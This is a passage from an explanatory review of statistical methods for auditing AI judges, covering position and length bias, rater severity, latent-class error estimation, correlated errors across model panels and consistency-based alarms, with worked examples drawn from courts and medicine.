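| 55% | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 60% | +0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |

In every row, Judge 2 is 0.41 more favourable to the affirmative than Judge 1. Adding more judges would reveal more such differences, but their verdicts still wouldn't show which row is true. Estimating even the difference takes a fair amount of data. With 100 debates per judge, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap about 15 percent of the time. With 500 each, it would do so less than 0.2 percent of the time.

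The shared term is easier to interpret when it measures slot instead of side, because any effect of slot is bias when the answers are written separately. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted such a model to MT-Bench, where one contestant, claude-v1, had appeared second far more often than first. They estimated a shared term of −0.165, which favours the second slot, and a standard deviation of 0.337 between judges. If the judges' biases are normally distributed, about 31 percent of judges favour the first slot.

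The printed 95 percent interval for the shared term runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The upper limit is probably a misprint for −0.076, since that would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. The spread between judges is harder to explain, because the paper describes the verdicts as GPT-4's and it is unclear which other judges the figure covers.

Adding a term for length is harder, because its effect can't be separated from quality when every answer has its own quality number and a fixed length. An analyst can lower the length term by any amount and raise the quality of the longer answers to match, without changing any prediction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, using a feature that marked whether an answer was terse or elaborated. Every value of the bias term fitted equally well, and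 using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

Software still returns a single estimate because the usual methods select small coefficients, which in effect assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The slot term does not have this problem because the same two answers appear in both orders. To get the same benefit for elaboration, Xu and colleagues had judges compare terse and elaborated versions of the same content. The AlpacaEval regression avoids the problem by giving one strength to each contestant instead of each answer, which is why it can count merit as length bias.

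### Scores and severity

A judge's general strictness doesn't affect paired contests, because a strict judge marks both contestants down equally. An auditor therefore needs scores to measure *severity*, which is how strict a judge is after allowing for the quality of what it judged.

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It extends the Rasch model to judges who give grades. For essay *n*, criterion *i* and judge *j*,

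log-odds of score *k* rather than *k* − 1 = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

θ is the essay's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and α is the judge's severity. The threshold τ is the difficulty of the step from one score to the next, since judges may hand out 4s freely and almost never give a 5.

Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.0, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.3. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.0, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a harsher judge with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are zero, so the two scores are equally likely.

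The model can compare judges only if common cases link them. *Subset reconnection*, from the manual for Winsteps, a program that fits the model, gives an example in which judges 1 and 2 score examinees 1 to 3, while judges 3 and 4 score examinees 4 to 7. If the second group gets higher scores, its examinees may be better or its judges may be more lenient. Infinitely many combinations of quality and severity fit the scores equally well. Having all four judges score one of the examinees would link the groups, but only weakly. *Judging Plans and Facets* points out that comparing raw scores avoids the problem only by assuming that all judges are equally severe.

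Automated judges are easy to link because every judge can score every case. But linking shows only how severe the judges are relative to each other, so harshness shared by all the judges looks like poor writing.

### How much automated judges differ

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve language models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points.

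Anyone choosing a judge by its correlation with human marks would have missed this, because taking 200 points off every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. All twelve correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56.

The 219-point spread came from the judges' own scores, and it stayed the same when Sunkavalli measured each judge from the panel's average. But the finding that eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than people depended on human marks. Those marks are a weak standard because they came from essay-correction websites, with one set per essay and no record of who gave them.

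Another 1,400 essays in English had two trained human raters each. On average, the two raters differed by about 1 percent of the score range or less, while the automated judges were spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. A range across eleven judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but on a comparable measure the automated judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

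A judge's severity also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring guide, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.89), but in English it changed much more (0.56).

To estimate severity in their study of hateful comments, Sachdeva and Boudol used a better human standard, a set of 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of the ten survey questions at the human values, then estimated the remaining parameters from nine language models' answers. A higher score means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

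All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they were more willing to call a comment hateful. Their severities ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant to call comments hateful (correlation 0.52). Comparing the models with people required human ratings, but the researchers could have ranked the models using only the models' answers.

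### When severity changes

*Differential rater functioning* is a change in a judge's severity with the group or condition being judged. It is differential item functioning (DIF) with the judge in place of the test question. An analyst can add a term for each combination of judge and group, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for the targets of hateful comments, or estimate severity separately in each condition and compare the estimates. If the groups contain different cases, the auditor needs to match them on a measure of quality that does not come from the suspect judge, because otherwise the matching is circular. The auditor does not need such a measure when both conditions use the same cases.

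The order of questions is a condition of the second kind. Sachdeva and Boudol asked the models about the same comments again, starting with the question about genocide instead of the one about sentiment. Most models became more reluctant to call comments hateful, though the change was significant only for the four least capable, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). The researchers measured the shift on the human scale, but they could have detected it from the models' answers alone.

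The published prompts show that the second version left the last two questions where they were. It also dropped an example from the question on dehumanisation, so some of the shift could come from the wording.

A change of model version can alter severity too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
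|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and detecting them required no human marks. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see the average fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. The models all ran on one hosting service, so the service's software may have contributed to the changes.

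Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement with human marks would stay the same after an update, which would make the change in severity hard to notice. The prediction failed because agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. That finding did depend on the human marks.

Severity can also depend on how good the work is. The judges gave the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points more than human raters did, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that were marked too generously. To remove it, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern held in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

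A single severity number also leaves out a judge's opinions of particular essays. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7 percent of the variance in the Brazilian scores, and disagreements specific to one judge and one essay accounted for another 14.3 percent. Subtracting each judge's average harshness would not remove those disagreements.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the standard model also treats raters as equally consistent and ignores the order in which they see cases. Their version lets a score depend on the previous case, and lets a rater become better or worse at telling cases apart during a session. Using a fresh session for each case prevents the previous case from affecting an automated judge's score, but an unannounced update could still change how the judge scores. An auditor can detect such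 a change by having the judge score the same cases again at intervals.

### One scale of quality

These models assume that a single number can describe the quality of each contestant or essay. In debates, an auditor can test that assumption from the log. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 84 percent of the time. If A and C instead each win half of their debates against each other, perhaps because A does worse against C's style, no set of quality numbers will fit all three results.

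The side term needs a similar check. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticises the usual assumption that an order effect is the same at every level of strength, since White's advantage in chess, for example, varies with the players' strength. Judges may also differ in how strongly they respond to quality. Xu, Tan and colleagues add a term for this in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), but they warn that it measures sensitivity to the panel's shared ranking, which may differ from the correct one.

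A scale can also be built from the answers of a panel of automated judges alone. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the statistical model to only the nine language models' answers, it ranked 5,990 comments much as people had (rank correlation 0.92). But the language models answered the most severe questions differently from people. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88 percent of both people and models called it violent, but 75 percent of people also thought it called for genocide, compared with 11 percent of the models.

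On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were also out of order. This can happen when judges jump from "disagree" to "agree" and rarely choose the answer in between. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so an auditor who checked only agreement would have missed the problem.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used the errors left over after fitting the many-facet model to ask whether the same cases are hard for people and automated judges to score. Seventeen language models with at most 14 billion parameters each scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already scored the summaries. The researchers fitted the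 many-facet model separately to the human and automated scores.

For each summary and criterion, they averaged the sizes of the gaps between the actual and predicted scores and called the result *residual hardness*. If the model predicts 4.2 for one judge and 3.6 for another, and the judges give 5 and 3, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.6 and the hardness is 0.7.

The two panels agreed moderately on quality (correlation 0.37) but very little on hardness (0.15). Here "hard" means above the panel's own median hardness. Consistency was hard for the automated judges in 75 percent of summaries and for people in 51 percent, while coherence was hard for the automated judges in 35 percent and for people in 57 percent. Each panel's hardness came from its own scores, so human ratings were needed only to compare the two panels.

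Some of the contrast between 0.37 and 0.15 may be noise, because each human hardness value draws on only eight scores, while each human quality estimate draws on 32. When Cong and colleagues averaged hardness over the four criteria, the hardness correlation rose to 0.28. Using only the experts and the seven largest models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 and left the one for hardness at 0.09, but each human hardness value then rested on three scores.

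Hardness also depends on the assumption that quality can be measured on one scale. Suppose a fluent summary contains an invented quotation, and every judge gives it 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency. With a single number for quality, the model predicts a score between 1 and 5 for both. Both then count as hard, even though the judges were unanimous. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that large residuals may come from a poorly fitting model as well as from disagreement between judges.

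### Independent errors

The many-facet model treats each rater as "an independent expert", in the words of Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. Once the model has accounted for quality, severity, criterion and threshold, the error in one score should not help predict the error in another.

Scores from the same judge often break this rule. A strong opening may raise a judge's scores for an essay's grammar, argument and structure alike, which testers call a *halo effect*. Sunkavalli measured it by correlating the unexplained parts of a judge's scores on different criteria. The average correlation was 0.26 for the automated judges on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for trained human raters on the English ones, which suggested that the automated judges had the stronger halo effect.

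A later check reversed the result. The automated judges scored two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and Sunkavalli fitted all the scores together. On the first set, the median judge's halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures had been between zero and 0.26 when the same people were analysed without the automated judges, so the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

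In another experiment, which needed no human marks, asking six cheaper judges to mark each criterion in a separate request cut their median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

Dependence this strong makes the model's margins of error unreliable, because five scores from one judge contain less information than five independent scores. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only to describe the data, and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages and by resampling whole essays.

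Errors shared between judges are harder to find. If all seventeen judges in the summary study overlooked an invented quotation and scored the summary highly on every criterion, the model would estimate its quality as high. The residuals would be small, and adding more judges that make the same error would make the estimate look more precise.

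## What disagreement between judges says about error

If only one side deserved to win a debate, two judges that name different winners cannot both be right. Likewise, a judge that picks a different winner when the two sides swap slots must be wrong at least once. Comparing judges can therefore expose some of their mistakes, but not those they all share.

### Judges who never see the same case

Courts usually give each case to a single judge, so nobody directly observes disagreements between judges. But if the court assigns cases at random, every judge gets a similar mix. Judges with different approval rates must then disagree about some cases, and Fischman works out how many.

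The example uses two justices of the US Supreme Court. Over ten terms, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal outcome in 29 percent of cases and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62 percent. Suppose we knew only these two rates. The justices disagree least if Ginsburg voted liberal in every case in which Thomas did, which leaves 62 − 29 = 33 percent of cases on which they differ. They disagree most if they never cast a liberal vote in the same case, which gives 29 + 62 = 91 percent. In general, for judges with rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of cases *D* on which they disagree satisfies

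|*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ *D* ≤ min(*r*₁ + *r*₂, 2 − *r*₁ − *r*₂)

Thomas and Ginsburg did in fact sit on the same cases, so Fischman could look up the true figure, which was 41 percent.

If every case has one right answer, each disagreement contains one wrong vote, as a flipped pair does, so the justices' error rates add up to at least 33 percent. This means at least one justice was wrong in at least 16.5 percent of cases, but the rates do not show which one.

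If two judges vote affirmative at the same overall rate, the lower bound on how often they disagree is zero. Splitting the cases by topic can raise it. Suppose two automated judges each vote affirmative in half of their debates, but one does so in 70 percent of debates about housing and 30 percent of debates about voting, and the other does the reverse. They must disagree on at least 40 percent of the debates on each topic, and therefore at least 40 percent overall.

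Some cases may have no single right answer, such as a debate on rent control that depends on values. Fischman calls these cases indeterminate. A judge can decide them either way without error, so they can account for some of the disagreement that would otherwise have to come from mistakes. If 13 percent of the cases were indeterminate, the two justices' error rates would have to add up to at least 20 percent. If 33 percent were, it is possible that neither justice was ever wrong. Fischman plots the lowest possible average error rate as a curve against the share of indeterminate cases.

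With many judges, the curve depends on how far apart their approval rates are. A judge who never errs must approve every claim the law requires them to approve, and may also approve any of the indeterminate ones. The approval rates of such judges can therefore differ by no more than the share of claims that are indeterminate.

Fischman applied this to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants that the New York immigration court decided in 2003. One judge granted 2 percent of claims and another granted 89 percent. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20 percent of the decisions were wrong. If a fifth of the claims were indeterminate, at least 10 percent were wrong. The judges could all have been faultless only if at least 84 percent of the claims were indeterminate.

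Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals. Applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a strict judge, so leaving those claims out would have hidden some of the difference between judges.

### Estimating each judge's error rate

If every judge decides every debate, an auditor can count who agreed with whom. *Latent-class estimation* uses those counts to estimate error rates, treating the right verdict as an unobserved variable, the latent class. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents an early version, used to estimate how often the people compiling medical records made mistakes when the true entry was unavailable.

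Consider three judges, each as accurate when the affirmative deserves to win as when the negative does. For each judge, let *c* be its share of right verdicts minus its share of wrong ones, so that a judge who is right 90 percent of the time has *c* = 0.8. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, it follows that

share of debates on which they agree − share on which they disagree = *c*₁*c*₂

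Suppose Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of debates, Judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and Judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The three products are then

*c*₁*c*₂ = 0.48, *c*₁*c*₃ = 0.32, *c*₂*c*₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *c*₁² = 0.64, so *c*₁ is 0.8. The other two are then 0.6 and 0.4. The group has therefore found, without an answer key, that the judges are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time.

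In a second solution, all three numbers are negative and the judges are right only 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time. Both solutions fit the verdicts equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the judges are right more often than wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's method to language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

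The full method lets each judge have a different error rate for each side. As before, *p* is the share of debates that the affirmative deserves to win, and *a* and *b* are a judge's chances of voting affirmative when it does and when it doesn't. The chance that two judges both vote affirmative is

*pa*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *p*)*b*₁*b*₂

and every other pattern of votes has a similar formula. Two judges can produce four patterns, whose shares must add up to 100 percent, so the log supplies three independent numbers. That is too few for the five unknowns (*p*, and an *a* and a *b* for each judge). Three judges produce eight patterns and so seven numbers, which match the seven unknowns.

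Dawid and Skene solve the equations by repeated guessing. The procedure usually starts with the majority vote as its first guess at the right verdicts and calculates each judge's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to give the more reliable judges more weight, revises its guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

Two judges are enough if the auditor has two sets of debates. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for medical tests. Each set supplies three numbers, and the resulting six match the six unknowns, which are *a* and *b* for each judge and *p* for each set. The method requires that the affirmative deserve to win more often in one set than in the other, and that each judge's *a* and *b* be the same in both. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* used this method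 where no available test was reliable enough to serve as the standard.

All of these calculations multiply the judges' error rates together, which is valid only if the errors are independent given the truth. Among the debates that the affirmative deserved to win, a mistake by Judge 1 must not make a mistake by Judge 2 any more likely.

### When judges share a bias

Suppose the worse speech is much longer in 20 percent of debates, and a judge biased towards length always picks it. In the other 80 percent, the judge is right 90 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent.

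If three such judges make independent errors in the other debates, each pair agrees on 85.6 percent of all debates. Each product is therefore 0.856 − 0.144 = 0.712, so *c*² = 0.712 and *c* is 0.84. The method gives each judge an estimated accuracy of 92 percent. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement, so a check of the model's fit would reveal no problem.

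The result is worse for a judge that does not share the bias. Suppose Judge 3 ignores length and is right in 90 percent of all debates.

| Judges | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three biased | 72% each | 92% each |
| Judges 1 and 2 biased | 72% each | 92% each |
| Judge 3 unbiased | 90% | 71% |

Judge 3 disagrees with the other two whenever they pick the long, bad speech, and the method counts those disagreements against it. A group that kept only the judges with the best estimated accuracy would discard its only good judge.

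This problem is well known in medical research. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that different tests often measure the same substance in the blood, so the same patients can cause errors in all of them. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* acknowledges that errors that tend to occur together make tests look too accurate, but argues that assuming independence is reasonable in some settings. With more than three tests, an analyst can add terms for correlated errors and check whether the model fits better. Those terms would help with a bias that only some of the judges share, but would do little about one that all of them share equally.

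*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without any assumption about how a panel's errors depend on one another, its verdicts are compatible with every value of *p* from 0 to 1. The proof uses the case where each pattern of votes is equally common among debates the affirmative deserved to win and debates it deserved to lose. The judges are then all responding to something unrelated to merit, so any *p* fits the log.

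Chen and colleagues can narrow the range only with outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose labelled debates showed that the panel's majority votes affirmative in at least 90 percent of the debates that the affirmative deserves to win, and negative in at least 80 percent of the rest. If the majority then votes affirmative in 60 percent of new debates, the affirmative deserved to win between 50 and 67 percent of them. This is true no matter how closely the judges' errors are linked, as long as the panel is as accurate on the new debates as on the labelled ones.

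### Juries and trial judges

Criminal trials provide a human example of two verdicts that can be compared without knowing the right answer. In a study of 290 American jury trials in 2000 and 2001, the presiding judges recorded how they would have decided without a jury. Spencer (2006) compared their decisions with the juries' verdicts in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*.

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
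|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

They agreed in 77 percent of trials. In a study from the 1950s that covered more than 3,500 trials, the figure was 80 percent.

Spencer's simplest estimate assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently. The agreement rate minus the disagreement rate then equals *c*², where *c* is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. For the recent trials *c*² is about 0.54, which implies that juries are right 87 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 89 percent for the older study.

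Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high. The judge and the jury heard the same witnesses, so a mistaken but confident witness could lead both to convict an innocent person. Shared errors of this kind raise the agreement rate, which raises the formula's estimate of accuracy. If they added 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate in the recent trials, correcting for them would lower the estimate from 87 to 82 percent; if they added 13.7 points, it would fall to 76 percent. The estimate is also too high if judges are more accurate than juries, which Spencer thinks likely because judges have more experience and sometimes see more evidence.

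(Whether the jury in that example made an error depends on what "right" means. Spencer distinguishes the verdict that the evidence justified from the verdict that matches what the defendant did. A conviction on strong but misleading evidence is right in the first sense and wrong in the second.)

*On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007) also gives a lower bound on error that does not assume judge and jury err independently. The two disagreed in 23 percent of trials, so the less accurate one must have been wrong in at least 11.5 percent.

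Spencer fitted a latent-class model to separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, also using judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. The model estimated that 17 percent of the jury verdicts were wrong, made up of 7 percent that were wrongful convictions and 10 percent that were wrongful acquittals. It also estimated that juries convicted about a quarter of the defendants they should have acquitted.

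The ratings help because judge and jury need to be independent only among trials with the same right verdict and the same ratings of the evidence. Strong but misleading evidence still violates that assumption. Spencer cites Vacek, who showed that positively correlated errors make Hui and Walter's method overstate accuracy, and conjectures that the same is true here. Even the 17 percent estimate may therefore be too low. The estimate also applies only to these trials, which came from four places not chosen to represent the country.

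### Alarms that need no answer key

An auditor who distrusts the independence assumption can work out which accuracies are possible instead of estimating the actual ones. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes listing every set of accuracies consistent with the judges' verdicts. If no set meets the auditor's standard, the auditor raises an alarm.

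Suppose two judges decide the same ten debates. Judge 1 votes affirmative eight times and Judge 2 twice. The group requires each judge to be right in at least half of the debates the affirmative deserved to win and at least half of those the negative deserved to win. It doesn't know how many debates the affirmative deserved to win, so it tries every number from zero to ten. The table shows five of them.

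| Debates the affirmative deserved to win | Judge 1's best possible score on the negative's debates | Judge 2's best possible score on the affirmative's debates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 4 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 6 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 8 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Judge 1 cast only two negative votes, so it was right about at most two of the debates the negative should have won. Judge 2 is limited in the same way on the debates the affirmative should have won. In every row, including the six not shown, at least one judge falls below half, so the alarm goes off, as it would for any standard above 40 percent.

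This version uses only each judge's totals. Comparing the verdicts debate by debate can rule out more possibilities. If both judges voted affirmative in five of ten debates, but never in the same one, their totals would be compatible with two perfect judges. But they would have disagreed in all ten debates, with one of them wrong each time. They would have made ten errors between them, so they could not both have been right more than half the time.

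If the debates have right answers and the arithmetic is correct, an alarm proves that at least one judge misses the standard, however the judges' errors are linked. It doesn't show which one. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't locate the fire or put it out.

The method is sound, but the arithmetic needs checking. Both papers use an example in which two graders compared 25 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, choosing A, B or a tie. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, and the other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. The later paper concludes that the two cannot both be more than 46 percent accurate on all three kinds of pair. But if A deserved to win 5 pairs and B 16, with 4 ties, both graders could be more than 60 percent accurate on every kind, so this example should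 not have raised an alarm.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that judges are accurate. The three judges who all favoured long speeches were unanimous in 78.4 percent of debates. One wrong vote is enough to explain each of the other debates, so if the judges shared those errors equally, each would be wrong only 7.2 percent of the time. A required accuracy of 90 percent would therefore trigger no alarm, although each judge is right only 72 percent of the time. When judges agree on every debate, the method cannot rule out any level of accuracy.

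Corrada-Emmanuel would apply the same test to the human experts who write answer keys. Experts who compared answers for MT-Bench agreed with one another about 80 percent of the time. If two experts agree that often, at least one of them must be wrong at least 10 percent of the time.

### How often language models err together

Recent measurements suggest that automated judges share a large part of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

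A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.39, the average error rate of nine judges varies by chance about as much as that of 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 2.6.

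Kohli repeated the test on two similar sets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

| Test | Majority of nine | Dawid and Skene's method | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests and nearly tied with it on the other. But an auditor would need an answer key to know which judge was best, so a panel may still be safer than one judge picked blindly. Dawid and Skene's method helped slightly on one test and did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

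Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. If judges of the same accuracy had erred independently, about 0.02 percent of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Some of the correlation could arise because certain items are hard for every judge. Kohli estimated that difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. Using models from different developers did not reduce the correlation much, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

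Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. I would discount that comparison, because the right answer was defined as the one most people gave. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their answer counts as correct, and the answer of any model that read it properly counts as wrong.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors are even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

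Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an error correlation of only 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges, but they were far less accurate. Adding five of these judges to six leading models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three models from different companies still did better alone, at 93.3 percent. A panel's errors can be more independent simply because its weaker members make more mistakes that the others don't share.

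Ignoring shared errors also makes comparisons look more certain than they are. An analyst might, for example, treat ten judges' votes on the same 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations. On repeated samples from one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result 79 percent of the time when they treated votes as independent, compared with 52 percent when they treated each pair as one observation. On mathematics questions, the choice of test almost never mattered.

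The research group could not measure how strongly its judges' errors are correlated, because that requires knowing which verdicts are errors. A correlation measured on another set of cases would be only a rough guide. For three Gemini models, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench and 0.32 on a set of safety questions.

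## Correcting an imbalance

The research group found that its judge favours whichever written case comes first on the page, and that it ruled for the negative in 560 of the 1,000 debates. The group can safely correct for the order, which has no bearing on who deserves to win. Evening out the two sides' wins is riskier, because it could make a good judge worse.

### Balancing the slots

To deal with position bias, an auditor can toss a coin for each pair to decide which answer comes first, or show every pair in both orders and count each verdict as half a win.

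Suppose model X wrote the better answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and model Y in the other 40. The judge picks the better answer in 80 pairs. In the remaining 20, it picks whichever answer comes first. X wrote the better answer in 12 of those 20.

| Printing order | X's share of wins | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 68% | 8% |
| Y always first | 48% | 12% |
| Random slots, on average | 58% | 10% |
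| Both orders | 58% | 10% |

With either remedy, neither model gains from its slot. But the judge still can't tell the answers apart in those 20 pairs, so a tenth of its verdicts are wrong. X's share comes out at 58 percent instead of 60 because the judge in effect splits the 20 pairs evenly.

Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but the group learns which 20 pairs flipped and could send them to a person or a better judge. If it assigned slots at random instead, it could not identify those pairs.

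### The April 2026 comparison

In the April 2026 study with the expanded answers, Soumik also compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain baseline. The five judges were models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and the answer key on about 200 LLMBar pairs. In the "both orders" columns, a judge's contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The "combined" strategy added instructions to reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria.

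| Judge | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, baseline | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
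| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy did best on MT-Bench and cost about a tenth of a cent per pair. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on LLMBar from 74 to 87 percent.

Soumik tested 20 changes from the baseline on MT-Bench, and five were gains significant at the 5 percent level. The paper gives both two and three as the number that survive a correction for multiple tests. Its regression supports three (the combined strategy for Claude and Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude), while a simpler paired test supports only the two from the combined strategy.

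Judging in both orders raised agreement for every judge on MT-Bench and lowered it for every judge on LLMBar. Ties probably explain most of this difference. People called 24 percent of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but four of the five judges originally did so on only 3 or 4 percent, so recording contradictory verdicts as ties brought the judges closer to the human labels. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie counts as a mistake. If a judge's verdict flips with the order, judging in only one order gives it an even chance of being right, and recording a tie gives up that chance. If a tie earned half a point, judging in both orders would leave the expected score unchanged.

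Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts show that a balanced count is weak evidence of accuracy. At first it chose the answer listed first 214 times and the other 174 times, a gap of 40. Judging each pair in both orders cut the gap to 14, close to the 13 in the human labels, but corrected only 19 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong.

Correcting one bias can also worsen another. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges feedback from a separate model trained to detect bias. With this feedback, Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on a test of length bias rose from 76 to 89 percent, but the share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders fell from 84 to 60 percent.

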